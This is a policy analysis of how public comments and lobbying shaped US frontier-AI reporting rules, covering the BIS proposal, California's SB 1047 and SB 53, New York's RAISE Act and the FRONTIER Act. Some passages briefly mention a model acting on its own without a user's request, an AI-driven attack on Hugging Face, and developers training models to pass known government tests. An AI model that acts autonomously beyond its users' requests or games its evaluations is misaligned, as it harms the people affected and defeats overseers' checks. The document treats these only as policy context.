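The Defense Production Act mentions studies of industry's ability to support the national defence, and BIS had long used it for industrial surveys. LawAI points out that earlier surveys described an industry at one point in time, while the AI rule would have let BIS collect information indefinitely and change its questions as the technology developed. The Act's wording is broad enough for BIS to make a serious argument that it covers the rule. But a question about supplying the military is more clearly linked to defence production than one about whether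 a chatbot could help a terrorist make a pathogen.

The Center for AI Policy supported the rule and urged Congress to authorise it explicitly, which would have removed much of the doubt about its legal basis. It also suggested that, when explaining the rule, BIS mention critical infrastructure, which appears in both the Act and the executive order.

The trade associations did not challenge BIS's authority. SIIA came closest when it asked for data "narrowly tailored" to national defence. The associations may have thought that a challenge would fail, or that a cooperative comment was more likely to reduce the number of reports required. Courts often refuse to hear objections that nobody raised during the consultation, so a company that later wanted to challenge BIS's authority might have needed another commenter to have raised the point.

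## Whether comments change rules, in studies of many rulemakings

The groups that commented on the BIS proposal asked for dozens of specific changes. Researchers have tried to measure how often such requests succeed, mostly in environmental, labour, transport and financial regulation. None of their statistical studies covers AI reporting rules. In other fields, comments seem to change rules, but less often than agencies' long replies imply, and detailed arguments are more effective than large numbers of comments.

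### How a comment could change a rule

A comment can tell an agency something it doesn't know. An engineer might show that a deadline is impossible to meet, or a scientist might point out that a required test misses the danger it is meant to find. In *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)*, Libgober and Rashin (2023) coded the information and threats in 300 comments on 30 rules from six financial regulators. According to Fan and Yao's (2026) summary in *Who Gets Heeded?*, most of the comments only gave information, and few threatened to involve the courts or Congress.

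A comment can also signal support or opposition without containing new facts. Agencies don't have to treat comments as votes, but their leaders answer to the president and depend on Congress for money, so they have reason to care who strongly opposes a rule.

Some commenters are mainly preserving objections for court. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research in which individuals mostly sent mass comments with little new information, while organised interests sent huge submissions that seemed aimed at "packing the record" for later lawsuits. According to *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*, a Yale Law Journal article, courts once treated an agency's duty to reply to comments as just part of their test for arbitrary rules, but the Supreme Court's *Perez* decision recast it as a separate procedural duty.

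Finally, organisations can make requests together. If a union, a university and a manufacturer all ask for the same thing, officials can be more confident that it doesn't serve just one company. Nelson and Yackee (2012) surveyed groups that had lobbied seven federal agencies, analysed the text of the rules, and found that coalitions had more effect when they were large and their members agreed. The Niskanen Center describes later research in which agencies responded especially to coalitions that combined different kinds of organisations.

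### Why companies organise more easily

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a rule would cost ten developers $10 million each and benefit 300 million people by $1 each. The rule is worth having, because the public would gain $300 million and the developers would lose $100 million. But each developer could sensibly spend $1 million fighting it, while nobody would give up an evening to defend a $1 benefit.

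The legal article *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) combines Olson's argument with the economist George Stigler's claim that industries tend to acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. According to work the article cites, AI may be especially prone to this because the technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

Olson's theory leaves out people who organise for reasons other than their own gain. Donors pay advocacy groups to act for the public, and in the sample of comments on the BIS proposal, AI safety groups outnumbered trade associations by seven to three.

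In 2010, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described a further advantage, which she called information capture. An agency has to consider every significant comment, and the law sets no limit on a comment's length. A company can therefore easily add technical detail that officials must work through. Officials then spend more of their time on the company's points, while smaller groups can't keep up and drop out. The company gains control over the decision without lying or bribing anyone.

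Even a narrow rule can produce a large record. Caputo (2026) reports in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that a recent change to one number in the US air quality standard for fine particles took three years, drew 700,000 comments and came with a 200-page explanation. Those figures are evidence of workload rather than capture, because they don't show who sent the comments or whether the comments had any effect. The citation counts from AI dockets, described earlier, are only a weak test of Wagner's idea.

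### Why agreement does not prove influence

Suppose an agency proposes that AI developers report four times a year. Ten organisations comment. Eight companies and trade associations ask for two reports a year, and two advocacy groups ask the agency to keep four. The final rule requires two.

All eight industry commenters got what they wanted, and neither advocacy group did. But several different histories could have led to that rule:

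| What happened | Final rule if nobody had commented | Did the comments change the rule? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Industry's cost figures persuaded the staff | Four reports | Yes |
| The staff realised they could review only two rounds a year | Two reports | No |
| The White House told the agency to reduce paperwork | Two reports | No |
| The agency always wanted two, and proposed four to leave room for a concession | Two reports | No |
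| Companies persuaded officials in private meetings | Two reports | No, but the companies did |

An agency may have planned a concession before it received any comments, and the docket would look the same as if the comments had prompted it. *When Will They Listen?*, Shapiro's study for the Mercatus Center, suggests that agencies may "over-propose" so that they can appear responsive later.

Counting successful comments can also mislead. An agency might receive eight industry comments and two advocacy comments on each of ten dockets, read none of them, and decide each docket by tossing a coin. If each side won five dockets, 40 industry comments and ten advocacy comments would count as successful. Industry would seem four times as successful, even though both sides won equally often and no comment had any effect.

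Tran and colleagues note that the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that a match between a rule and one group's wishes does not establish capture. Under his test, a researcher must give a defensible account of the public interest, show that policy moved away from it and towards what industry wanted, and show that industry worked for the move and plausibly caused it.

In the example, we know only that the rule moved towards industry's request. A researcher would have to show that four reports would have served the public better, which isn't obvious if the agency had time to read only two. The researcher would also need evidence that industry caused the change, such as an internal memo that relied on a company's figures, or drafts that changed soon after a meeting. If those figures were correct, industry would have influenced the rule without capturing the agency.

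### Business influence

Marissa Golden (1998) compared comments with final rules in 11 rulemakings at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the federal highway safety and housing agencies. Businesses sent most of the comments on the environmental and highway rules, but she found no undue business influence on the results.

Yackee and Yackee (2006) reached the opposite conclusion after studying more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They coded whether each commenter wanted more or less regulation, and whether the final rule regulated more or less than the proposal. Agencies moved towards what business commenters wanted but not towards what other commenters wanted. Business had more influence when it sent a larger share of the comments.

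The later study is probably the better guide to business influence. Golden's 11 rules were too few to reveal a moderate advantage, and Yackee and Yackee measured the direction of change rather than agreement with the final rule. They still couldn't rule out another cause that pushed rules in the same direction, such as White House pressure to cut costs. A single scale of more or less regulation also hides trade-offs, since an agency could shorten a deadline but exempt half the companies.

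In his Mercatus Center study of rules with large economic effects, Shapiro found that agencies made changes on 42 per cent of the issues commenters raised. They made a change more than half the time when a commenter only wanted clearer language, but significantly less often when the commenter wanted a different policy. Objections to a rule's legal basis drew the most detailed replies but rarely changed the policy.

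If reporting rules follow this pattern, a request to define "training" more clearly would be more likely to succeed than a request to replace quarterly reports with annual ones. But a request for clarity isn't always minor. As the BIS comments showed, the method of counting a model's training operations can determine whether its developer has to report.

### Mass comment campaigns

The Federal Communications Commission received more than 20 million comments on its 2017 net neutrality rule, and the EPA received over 4 million on its 2014 Clean Power Plan, according to the Center for Progressive Reform. Individuals wrote about 93 per cent of the 8.27 million comments in *DOCKET* (2026), a collection for testing how well AI systems can give feedback on US rules.

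Judge-Lord (2021) used plagiarism-detection methods to match individual comments to the campaigns behind them. He found that 100 organisations had mobilised over 80 per cent of the public comments he studied, and that most of those organisations belonged to public-interest coalitions. Mass campaigns are therefore mainly a civil society tactic, unlike most other forms of lobbying.

Comment campaigns don't seem to work well as a direct appeal to an agency. Balla and colleagues (2022) found that the EPA was less responsive to campaigns on its rules than to detailed technical comments. In *Policy Influence*, Judge-Lord grouped commenters into coalitions and checked a random sample of rules by hand to see whether each coalition got the result it wanted. He found little evidence that a campaign directly improved a coalition's chances.

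A campaign may still help by attracting politicians. Coalitions with more members of Congress were more likely to win, and large campaigns tended to have more of them on their side. Judge-Lord argues in his *Conclusion* that this is the most likely way for public pressure to affect a rule, though he acknowledges that a prominent issue may attract campaigners and politicians independently.

*Why Comment?* (Kinnard, 2026) gives some reason for doubt. Kinnard examined congressional comments on rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, proposed between 2010 and 2022. The SEC was no more responsive to committee chairs and majority-party members than to other members, but it responded more to higher-quality comments. The two results may be compatible, because Judge-Lord counted how many legislators joined a coalition, while Kinnard compared legislators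 with one another. Kinnard also measured responsiveness by whether the SEC cited a comment in its final rule, and an agency can cite a comment without acting on it.

### Replies without changes

Alexander Love (2026) studied 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 in *Hearing, not heeding*, checking whether the binding text of each rule had changed in response to the comments that the agency cited. Fan and Yao, and Tran and colleagues, both report that about two-thirds of the citations came with no such change.

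Agencies often cited comments they rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love attributes this to agencies building a record they can defend in court while keeping their freedom to decide. A group with good lawyers can therefore get a careful reply because it might sue, even when the agency rejects its argument. Treating citations as a sign of influence would overstate how much such groups achieve.

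*DOCKET* gives the example of a 2017 EPA document on renewable fuel, in which the agency gave commenters a specific answer to each point but made no change. Some commenters wanted to move the duty to supply renewable fuel to companies further down the supply chain, including the "position holders" who own fuel at storage terminals. The EPA replied that the petitioners had not shown this would make the programme work better. It added that the law allowed it to put the duty on refineries, importers or blenders, and that position holders were none of these.

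Love's result is still compatible with considerable influence, since about a third of the citations came with a change. That figure isn't the success rate for comments in general, because it leaves out comments that agencies never cited, and an agency may cite 20 comments when it explains one amendment.

Counting changes also misses the influence of commenters who wanted a rule left as proposed. If an advocacy group helps an agency defend quarterly reports against industry pressure, the group has succeeded even though the text stays the same. And because all the rules Love studied were issued, the study can't show whether opponents persuaded an agency to abandon a proposal.

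### One obligation at a time

Most of this research measures change in a whole rule or in an issue within it. A long rule can contain hundreds of separate duties, and an agency may tighten one while deleting another. In *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, whose title gives his main result, Andrew Leahey argues for measuring each duty separately.

Fan and Yao took that approach to 36 EPA rulemakings from 2010 to 2022:

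1. They paired each proposed rule with its final version. Software and a language model then extracted every obligation, meaning a statement of who must, must not or may do something.
2. The language model read 70,075 comments and decided which obligations each one addressed, and whether the commenter supported or opposed them.
3. Another program compared the proposed and final wording. It classified each obligation as unchanged, lightly edited, substantively modified or dropped.

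Seven of the rulemakings produced no usable obligations. The other 29 contained 12,243 proposed obligations.

The EPA revised 69 per cent of the 168 obligations that at least five commenters addressed, compared with 51.5 per cent of the rest. The evidence that comments influenced revisions was much weaker when Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rulemaking. The odds of revision were 1.54 times as high for the heavily discussed obligations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.83 to 2.87, so there may be no difference. A controversial rule may attract many comments and also change a lot because of lawsuits or White House review. Pooling such rules with less controversial ones would produce a link between comments and revisions even if officials ignored every comment.

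The EPA also mostly revised obligations on which the researchers found no comment. Commenters addressed 684 obligations, while the EPA revised about 6,330. Even if those included all 684, about 89 per cent of the revised obligations had no matching comment.

That figure probably understates the role of organisations. Many of them submit their comments as PDF attachments, and 57 per cent of all EPA comments in the wider collection consisted only of attachments. Fan and Yao recovered the text of just 1,634 attachments from the 36 rulemakings. If a trade association criticised an obligation in a PDF they did not recover, the obligation could appear to have drawn no comment.

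#### Opposition, support and type of commenter

The EPA revised 62 per cent of obligations with at least one opponent and 68 per cent of those with at least one supporter, and some obligations had both. The difference could easily be due to chance. Fan and Yao conclude that the agency was not simply adding up preferences, but the result is weak evidence for this because they did not record whether each revision loosened or tightened the obligation. If the EPA had loosened every obligation that commenters opposed and tightened every one they supported, the revision rates would be identical even though the commenters had got everything they wanted.

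Fan and Yao also compared organisations with individuals, using heavily discussed obligations that the EPA had edited or modified. Organisations were the majority of commenters on 70 of these obligations. The EPA changed what companies had to do in 57 of the 70 (81 per cent) and changed only the wording in the other 13. It changed what companies had to do in 43 of the remaining 45 obligations (96 per cent). Within individual rulemakings, the evidence for a difference was again inconclusive.

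This comparison can't show whether industry has more influence than civil society, because it puts both in the same category. It also relies on guesses from comment titles, since the data didn't include organisations' names. With a stricter way of guessing, organisations were the majority on only four of 111 obligations.

The researchers compared 150 pairs of obligations by hand and found that the program often misclassified real changes as light editing because the wording was similar. Their corrections reduced the number of obligations counted as lightly edited in this comparison from 58 to 15. The same problem would affect a study of reporting rules, where replacing "quarterly" with "annual" changes one word but removes three out of four reports.

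Fan and Yao argue that the main inequality arises before an agency responds to anyone, because only some people have the resources to find and contest a particular obligation. This is plausible and fits what is known about short deadlines and small staffs in AI consultations. But they did not measure commenters' resources, so their argument is an interpretation of their results rather than a finding.

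### What insiders say

Tran and colleagues report that Topazian and colleagues (2024) surveyed 115 former EPA regulators, who similarly said they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations. Officials may be more willing to say they were persuaded by evidence than by political pressure, so the survey is a better guide to which comments they found useful than to which ones changed their decisions.

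Wei and colleagues (2024) asked 17 AI policy experts how AI companies influence policy in general. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means shaping which problems and solutions governments consider. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information. These counts don't measure how well each method works. But if the experts are right about agenda-setting, much of the companies' influence comes before a government publishes anything for comment.

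### Influence before and outside the comment period

Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) found a similar pattern in the records of 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution. Before the agency published a proposal, industry had an average of about 84 informal contacts with it per rule, while public interest groups had fewer than one.

Contact doesn't prove influence, and the EPA had good reason to talk to factories about their equipment. But early access is valuable because the final rule must be a logical outgrowth of the proposal. A group that first asks for a major new duty during the comment period may be too late to get it into that rule.

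These contacts are also a problem for every study that compares proposals with final rules. If companies persuade an agency to leave a requirement out of its proposal, they have nothing left to ask for. The final rule matches the proposal, and the researcher records no industry influence.

Birhane and colleagues (2026) examine other routes of influence over AI policy in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, these include former policymakers who take jobs with AI companies, large political donations, and officials who own shares in the companies they regulate. The researchers draw lessons from campaigns against tobacco, drug and oil companies, such as binding rules on contact between government and industry.

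Examples like these show that companies have routes to officials that most advocacy groups can't afford, but not how often those routes change a rule. To find that out, a researcher would need the same kind of evidence of causation that Carpenter demands for comments.

### What should apply to AI reporting rules

Specific, technical comments are probably also valuable for any AI reporting rule that goes through notice and comment. Former regulators say they want such comments, Balla and colleagues found that they do better than mass campaigns, and agencies have the same legal duty to answer serious objections in every field. An advocacy group should therefore get more from one well-supported amendment to a reporting clause than from 10,000 signatures. This is less certain for requests for information and legislative hearings, where nobody has to reply.

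Industry's head start before publication probably applies to frontier AI reporting rules too, and could be larger there. BIS expected its rule to cover at most 15 companies and had already sent a compulsory survey to developers it had identified. Officials can talk to 15 companies individually, and a group that small can organise easily, as Olson's theory predicts.

Yackee and Yackee found that business had more influence when it sent a larger share of the comments. This finding is less useful for a frontier AI rule, which would cover so few developers that three trade associations could speak for all of them, and their share of the comments would be a poor measure of their strength.

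Secrecy may give AI developers a greater advantage than the companies in these studies had. Outside scientists can measure a factory's pollution, but they can't examine an unreleased model unless its developer lets them.

Public attention could help civil society, but it is harder to predict. The rules Yackee and Yackee studied drew an average of fewer than 60 comments each, so their results mostly describe routine rulemaking. A reporting rule proposed after the AI hacking incidents of 2026 might attract many more comments, as well as attention from members of Congress, unless its technical subject discourages people.

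The president's view may also matter more for AI than for many of the rules in these studies. Caputo describes a June 2026 Supreme Court ruling that ended Congress's power to protect the heads of expert agencies from removal by the president. The ruling matters less for BIS, which is part of the Commerce Department, than for independent agencies such as the SEC. Fan and Yao found that the link between comments and revisions was weakest in rules finalised under the Trump administration, though they call that analysis exploratory.

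## What became of US reporting rules after the public was consulted

The statistical studies compare proposed rules with final ones, which is impossible for the BIS proposal because BIS never published a final version. The reporting rules that did take effect in the United States came from state legislatures, where much of the bargaining happens in private. Researchers can still follow each draft to its outcome and ask whether a comment, a negotiation or an election best explains the changes.

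### The end of the BIS proposal

BIS stopped taking comments on 11 October 2024. Donald Trump won the presidential election 25 days later, and on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, he revoked the executive order behind the proposal. Three days after that, he issued a new order requiring officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked one and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy.

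BIS seems never to have finalised the proposal or formally withdrawn it. In 2026, AGORA's archive still listed the US Department of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) as proposed but not enacted. A separate tracker based on Federal Register data showed no matching final rule.

The repeal of the 2023 order on AI removed only part of the draft's legal basis. The draft also cited the Defense Production Act and a 2012 order that delegates the president's powers under that Act, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could arguably still have demanded the information. But BIS explained in the draft's preamble that the 2023 order had directed the Commerce Department to require the reports. After the repeal, BIS had no instruction to require them, and the president opposed the policy.

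### What a stalled rule can show about its comments

The outcome is almost no evidence of which comments were persuasive. The president would have revoked the order on the same day whether the safety groups had persuaded BIS's staff to add prompt reports of new capabilities or the trade associations had persuaded them to ask for reports only once a year. The public would have seen the same result in either case.

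A final rule would have included BIS's answers to the main objections, and researchers could have compared its text with the draft. Without one, they would need internal drafts or interviews with officials to learn how BIS responded to the comments. Companies avoided having to file the reports, but none of the three trade associations had asked BIS to drop them, so the stalled rule should not be counted as a success for the industry's comments.

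Timing better explains why BIS did not finalize the rule. BIS published the proposal 55 days before the election, and the comment period closed 101 days before the inauguration. Federal agencies often need a year or more to turn a proposal into a final rule.

BIS did finish another complicated AI rule in that period, the January 2025 controls on exports of chips and model weights. The law firm briefing *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, from Jenner & Block, notes that this rule also used a computing threshold to decide which models it covered. BIS issued it without taking comments first, so it had no objections to answer beforehand. The agency may simply have cared more about exports, but the duty to consult may also have kept it from finishing the reporting rule. An agency that wants a reporting rule to survive a change of president should probably propose it early in a term.

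The comments could still have influenced other lawmakers, but the states can't have first got the ideas of incident deadlines and whistleblower protection from the BIS docket. California's SB 1047 already had both before BIS asked for comments. The later state laws also contain them, and several safety groups had asked BIS for similar measures, namely prompt warnings and a channel for employees.

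### California's veto and second attempt

California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed one frontier AI bill by state senator Scott Wiener and signed another a year later. The vetoed bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, hire outside auditors every year, and report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours.

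One company clearly influenced that bill. In July 2024, Anthropic wrote to legislators proposing amendments that would drop a planned regulatory body and limit the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. In August, legislators removed the body and narrowed the power to sue, and Wiener credited Anthropic's suggestions. This is much better evidence of influence than a match between a comment and a final text, because the request came first and the bill's author said it had mattered. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it.

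Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models whether or not they were used in risky settings, even though smaller ones could be just as dangerous. Less than two weeks later, Encode Justice argued for a stronger BIS rule by making the same point about small models.

The governor turned to a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. They published a draft report on 18 March 2025, accepted public feedback for three weeks and released the final version in June. The group had no legal duty to respond to the feedback, just as an agency has no duty to respond to comments on a request for information.

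The draft had already recommended a system for reporting incidents, protection for whistleblowers and outside assessment of risks, so public feedback may have improved these recommendations but did not produce them. The group's larger effect was probably political, in that it gave a governor who had just vetoed a bill some expert grounds for signing a different one.

When SB 53 was introduced in early 2025, it contained whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster. In July, Wiener added duties to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, citing the final report released about three weeks earlier. That version also required outside audits from 2030, but the bill's backers later dropped that requirement to address opponents' concerns. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September, and Newsom signed it on the anniversary of his veto.

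The second bill, SB 53, was more favorable to companies than SB 1047. It gave them 15 days instead of 72 hours to report incidents and dropped the duty to take reasonable care. Legislators also narrowed the definition of an incident. SB 1047 included a model acting on its own without a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. An attack like the one on Hugging Face in 2026 might have qualified under that definition, although a developer could have disputed how much the risk had increased. The state said the attack did not qualify under SB 53.

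It is unclear who asked for the narrower definition. The advocacy groups that sponsored SB 53 still obtained a binding law, which they had failed to do a year earlier, so they may have considered the compromise worthwhile.

#### How California collects incident reports

SB 53 left the state's emergency office little to consult the public about, because the law already specifies what a report must contain: the date, why the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved the company's internal use of a model. The law doesn't require the office to ask for public views on the form, and it is unclear whether the office did so informally.

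The Department of Technology's annual review of the definitions is a better opportunity. The first review is due by 1 January 2027, and the department must take outside input into account. Groups that want the state to be told about the next Hugging Face attack should probably concentrate on that review, although only the legislature can change the definition of an incident.

### New York's amended law

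New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, but only after legislators agreed to amend it, as Davis Polk's *New York Joins California Regulating Development Frontier AI Models* explains. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

The table compares the two versions, based on the bill's text and two briefings by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) and *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Information on the original penalties comes from Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, and information on the audit comes from Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*.

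| | Before the amendment | After the amendment | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Large" developer | More than $100 million spent on computing power for training | Annual revenue above $500 million | Covers different companies |
| Harm the law aims to prevent | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion | Stricter |
| Who reports incidents | Large developers | All frontier developers | Stricter |
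| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours | None |
| Incidents covered | Included a model acting on its own, or theft of its weights, if this showed an increased risk of critical harm | Mostly events that have injured people | Weaker |
| Outside audit | Every year | None | Weaker |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Weaker |
| Power to write further rules | None | Department of Financial Services | Stricter |
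| Cost of oversight | No charge to developers | Shared among large developers | Stricter |

A start-up that spends $200 million on training and earns $50 million a year would have counted as a large developer under the first version's threshold but not under the second's. It would still have to report incidents, but it would not face a fine for failing to do so. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from 2 per cent of annual revenue to 0.2 per cent.

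#### Who asked for the changes

Hochul is the only person whose role is well documented. In her signing memorandum, she said the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Her solution was to align it with California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the two states now require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports and use the same definition of catastrophic risk.

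TechCrunch reported in December 2025 that Hochul had proposed scaling back the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. The lower penalties and narrower definition of an incident are consistent with that report, but the new regulator and the charge on large developers are not. Companies may have cared more about having the same rules in both states than about having the weakest rules in either.

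Federal pressure may also have encouraged Hochul to copy California, since a law that matches one already in force is harder to attack as part of a confusing patchwork of state laws. Eight days before she signed the bill, President Trump ordered federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that he presented a single national framework as a way to keep pace with China.

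The 72-hour deadline remained in place through all of this. The bill's sponsors may have insisted on it, or companies may not have objected much once the definition covered so few events. A short deadline is also little burden to a developer that almost never has anything to report.

#### The regulator's first decisions

According to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, Hochul brought together the state's financial regulator, technology office and homeland security division to do the early work on implementing the law, then appointed Marc Gilman as the new AI office's first full-time employee. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the office opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. Large developers then had 52 days to register.

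Neither of these accounts mentions a public comment period, nor does the National Law Review's compliance guide. The Department of Financial Services may have consulted people informally, but state law doesn't require it to take comments on guidance or a web form.

The public probably lost little by this, because the main decision in the guidance was the filing deadline for quarterly risk summaries, and the statute had already fixed most of the rest. A rule on what those summaries must contain would matter far more, and the department would have to consult the public on it. The amendment gave the department the power to make such rules, which moved future arguments about reporting from private negotiations with the governor to a procedure open to advocacy groups.

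New York Governor Kathy Hochul has said she will look for ways to build on the law, according to WRFA. She also opened a research centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million in donations and capital funding, that will help the new office review companies' safety frameworks. The centre will give the state some expertise that doesn't come from developers.

### Federal pressure on the states

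Public comments had little to do with the failure of a reporting bill in Utah. HB 286 would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days. It passed a House committee without opposition. On 12 February 2026, a White House office wrote to the Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) concludes that the administration helped stop it. The timing makes this likely, although state bills often fail without federal opposition.

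Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the bill, won a primary against a sitting state senator in June with 69.5 per cent of the vote. He plans to bring the bill back.

The administration did consult the public on one part of its campaign against state laws. On 1 July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted to seek comment on a policy statement saying that some state AI laws conflict with federal law and are therefore invalid. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the agency "does not have the authority to preempt state law", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The statement was still a proposal in late November. It concerns AI laws in general, not reporting duties specifically, and agencies don't have to answer comments on policy statements as they do for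 binding rules.

Industry's written objections have failed too. The trade association CCIA opposed a broad AI bill in Connecticut at a hearing and then asked the governor to veto it, but he signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

### The secret framework for reviewing models

In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, directing a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers would give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release. De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the White House has decided to keep the framework secret.

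The rule BIS proposed in 2024 would only have required companies to answer questions about their own tests, whereas officials can now test the models themselves. Yet the public could read and criticise the BIS draft, but not the framework before it was adopted. Companies take part in the framework voluntarily, so the order imposes no binding rule on them and the law did not require a public consultation.

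Some of the secrecy is justified on security grounds. A company that knew the exact tests could train its model to pass them, and a hostile government could learn which weaknesses American officials worry about. The voluntary design also fits the administration's stated preference for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Companies benefit because they can say that a model has completed a government review.

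De Mooy, a consultant on AI governance, accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable and that officials should keep some technical details classified. But she wants the government to publish what makes a model subject to review, how long a review can last and how a developer can appeal. She points out that export controls have worked this way for decades, with public thresholds for encryption and computer hardware but classified assessment methods.

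De Mooy also writes that the process has relied on government pressure, and that developers probably decided resisting would be worse for them than complying. While officials were writing the framework, an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks. About 100 organisations had access to restricted models, but the government did not publish how it chose those organisations.

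Her article is an opinion piece, and she infers some of the informal process from events. But the shutdown is hard to reconcile with a purely voluntary system. It also changes part of the argument about reporting, because advocates who wrote to BIS in 2024 could not say what the government would do with an alarming report. In 2026 the government showed it could stop a company's models for almost three weeks, but under a power with no published criteria for its use.

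The public may now also learn less about the results of government testing. De Mooy cites reports that the administration told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to stop publishing its assessments of models. She proposes publishing yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. The security argument for secrecy doesn't apply to these figures because they would reveal nothing about the tests.

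### Anthropic's private draft

Companies can also draft laws themselves. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary from November, says Anthropic privately shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress. The bill would require the largest developers to test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators would have to report certain imminent risks within 72 hours.

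That last duty goes further than the state laws in one respect, because it could produce a warning before anyone is hurt. Other clauses would protect developers. The government could block a model only to prevent a foreseeable, near-term disaster on the scale that the state laws treat as catastrophic. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could suspend a model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in such limits after the 19-day shutdown, but other developers and the customers who depend on their models would also benefit.

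The company says it aims to guard against the most serious risks without stifling innovation. It had published the ideas behind the bill in June, so the public could at least discuss those. But outsiders can't suggest better wording for a text they haven't seen, and small differences in wording can matter a great deal, as California's and New York's definitions of an incident show.

Advocacy groups also help write bills, and sending a draft to a legislator is not improper. Three such groups sponsored SB 53, but California publicly identifies a bill's sponsors, and critics could read each version as it changed. The same would be true of Anthropic's bill if a member of Congress introduced it, but by then the company would have set the starting point for everyone else's amendments.

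The draft would also override some state laws on incident reporting. If it passed unchanged, developers might no longer have to follow rules that advocacy groups had spent two years negotiating.

### The FRONTIER Act before and after the election

The leading federal bill on frontier reporting began with a public draft. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. For three years, it would have blocked state laws on how companies build AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Twelve days after the draft's release, 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against the three-year block.

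The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills and introduced the one on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would require developers to publish information about their models, report safety incidents and submit to outside review. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) gives the sponsors' reasons, which include protecting Americans from catastrophe and sparing companies a patchwork of state rules.

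Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI systems, thanked the bill's two sponsors for inviting scrutiny of the draft and making "substantive improvements from across the field". It did not say what had changed or who had suggested the changes. Fathom had long campaigned for the kind of outside review in the bill, so it had good reason to be pleased.

The largest developers also liked parts of the bill. OpenAI endorsed mandatory outside audits but not the bill as a whole, according to CBS News (*OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, said in September that both developers and safety advocates supported disclosure and outside audits. This shared support helps the bill's chances but makes influence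 harder to trace, because if Congress does require audits, the outcome won't show which side persuaded it.

They disagreed about state laws. The July bill would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office said it would bring the California, New York and Illinois safety laws under federal control.

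Democrats won majorities in both chambers on 3 November. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a new version that would override only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she was also expanding incident reporting and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. By the end of November, she had not published the full text.

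The election most likely explains this change. State lawmakers had objected in June to overriding state laws, but Trahan still included a version of the idea in July, when her party was in the minority and she needed Republican votes. She dropped most of it sixteen days after her party won control, though the arguments were largely the same.

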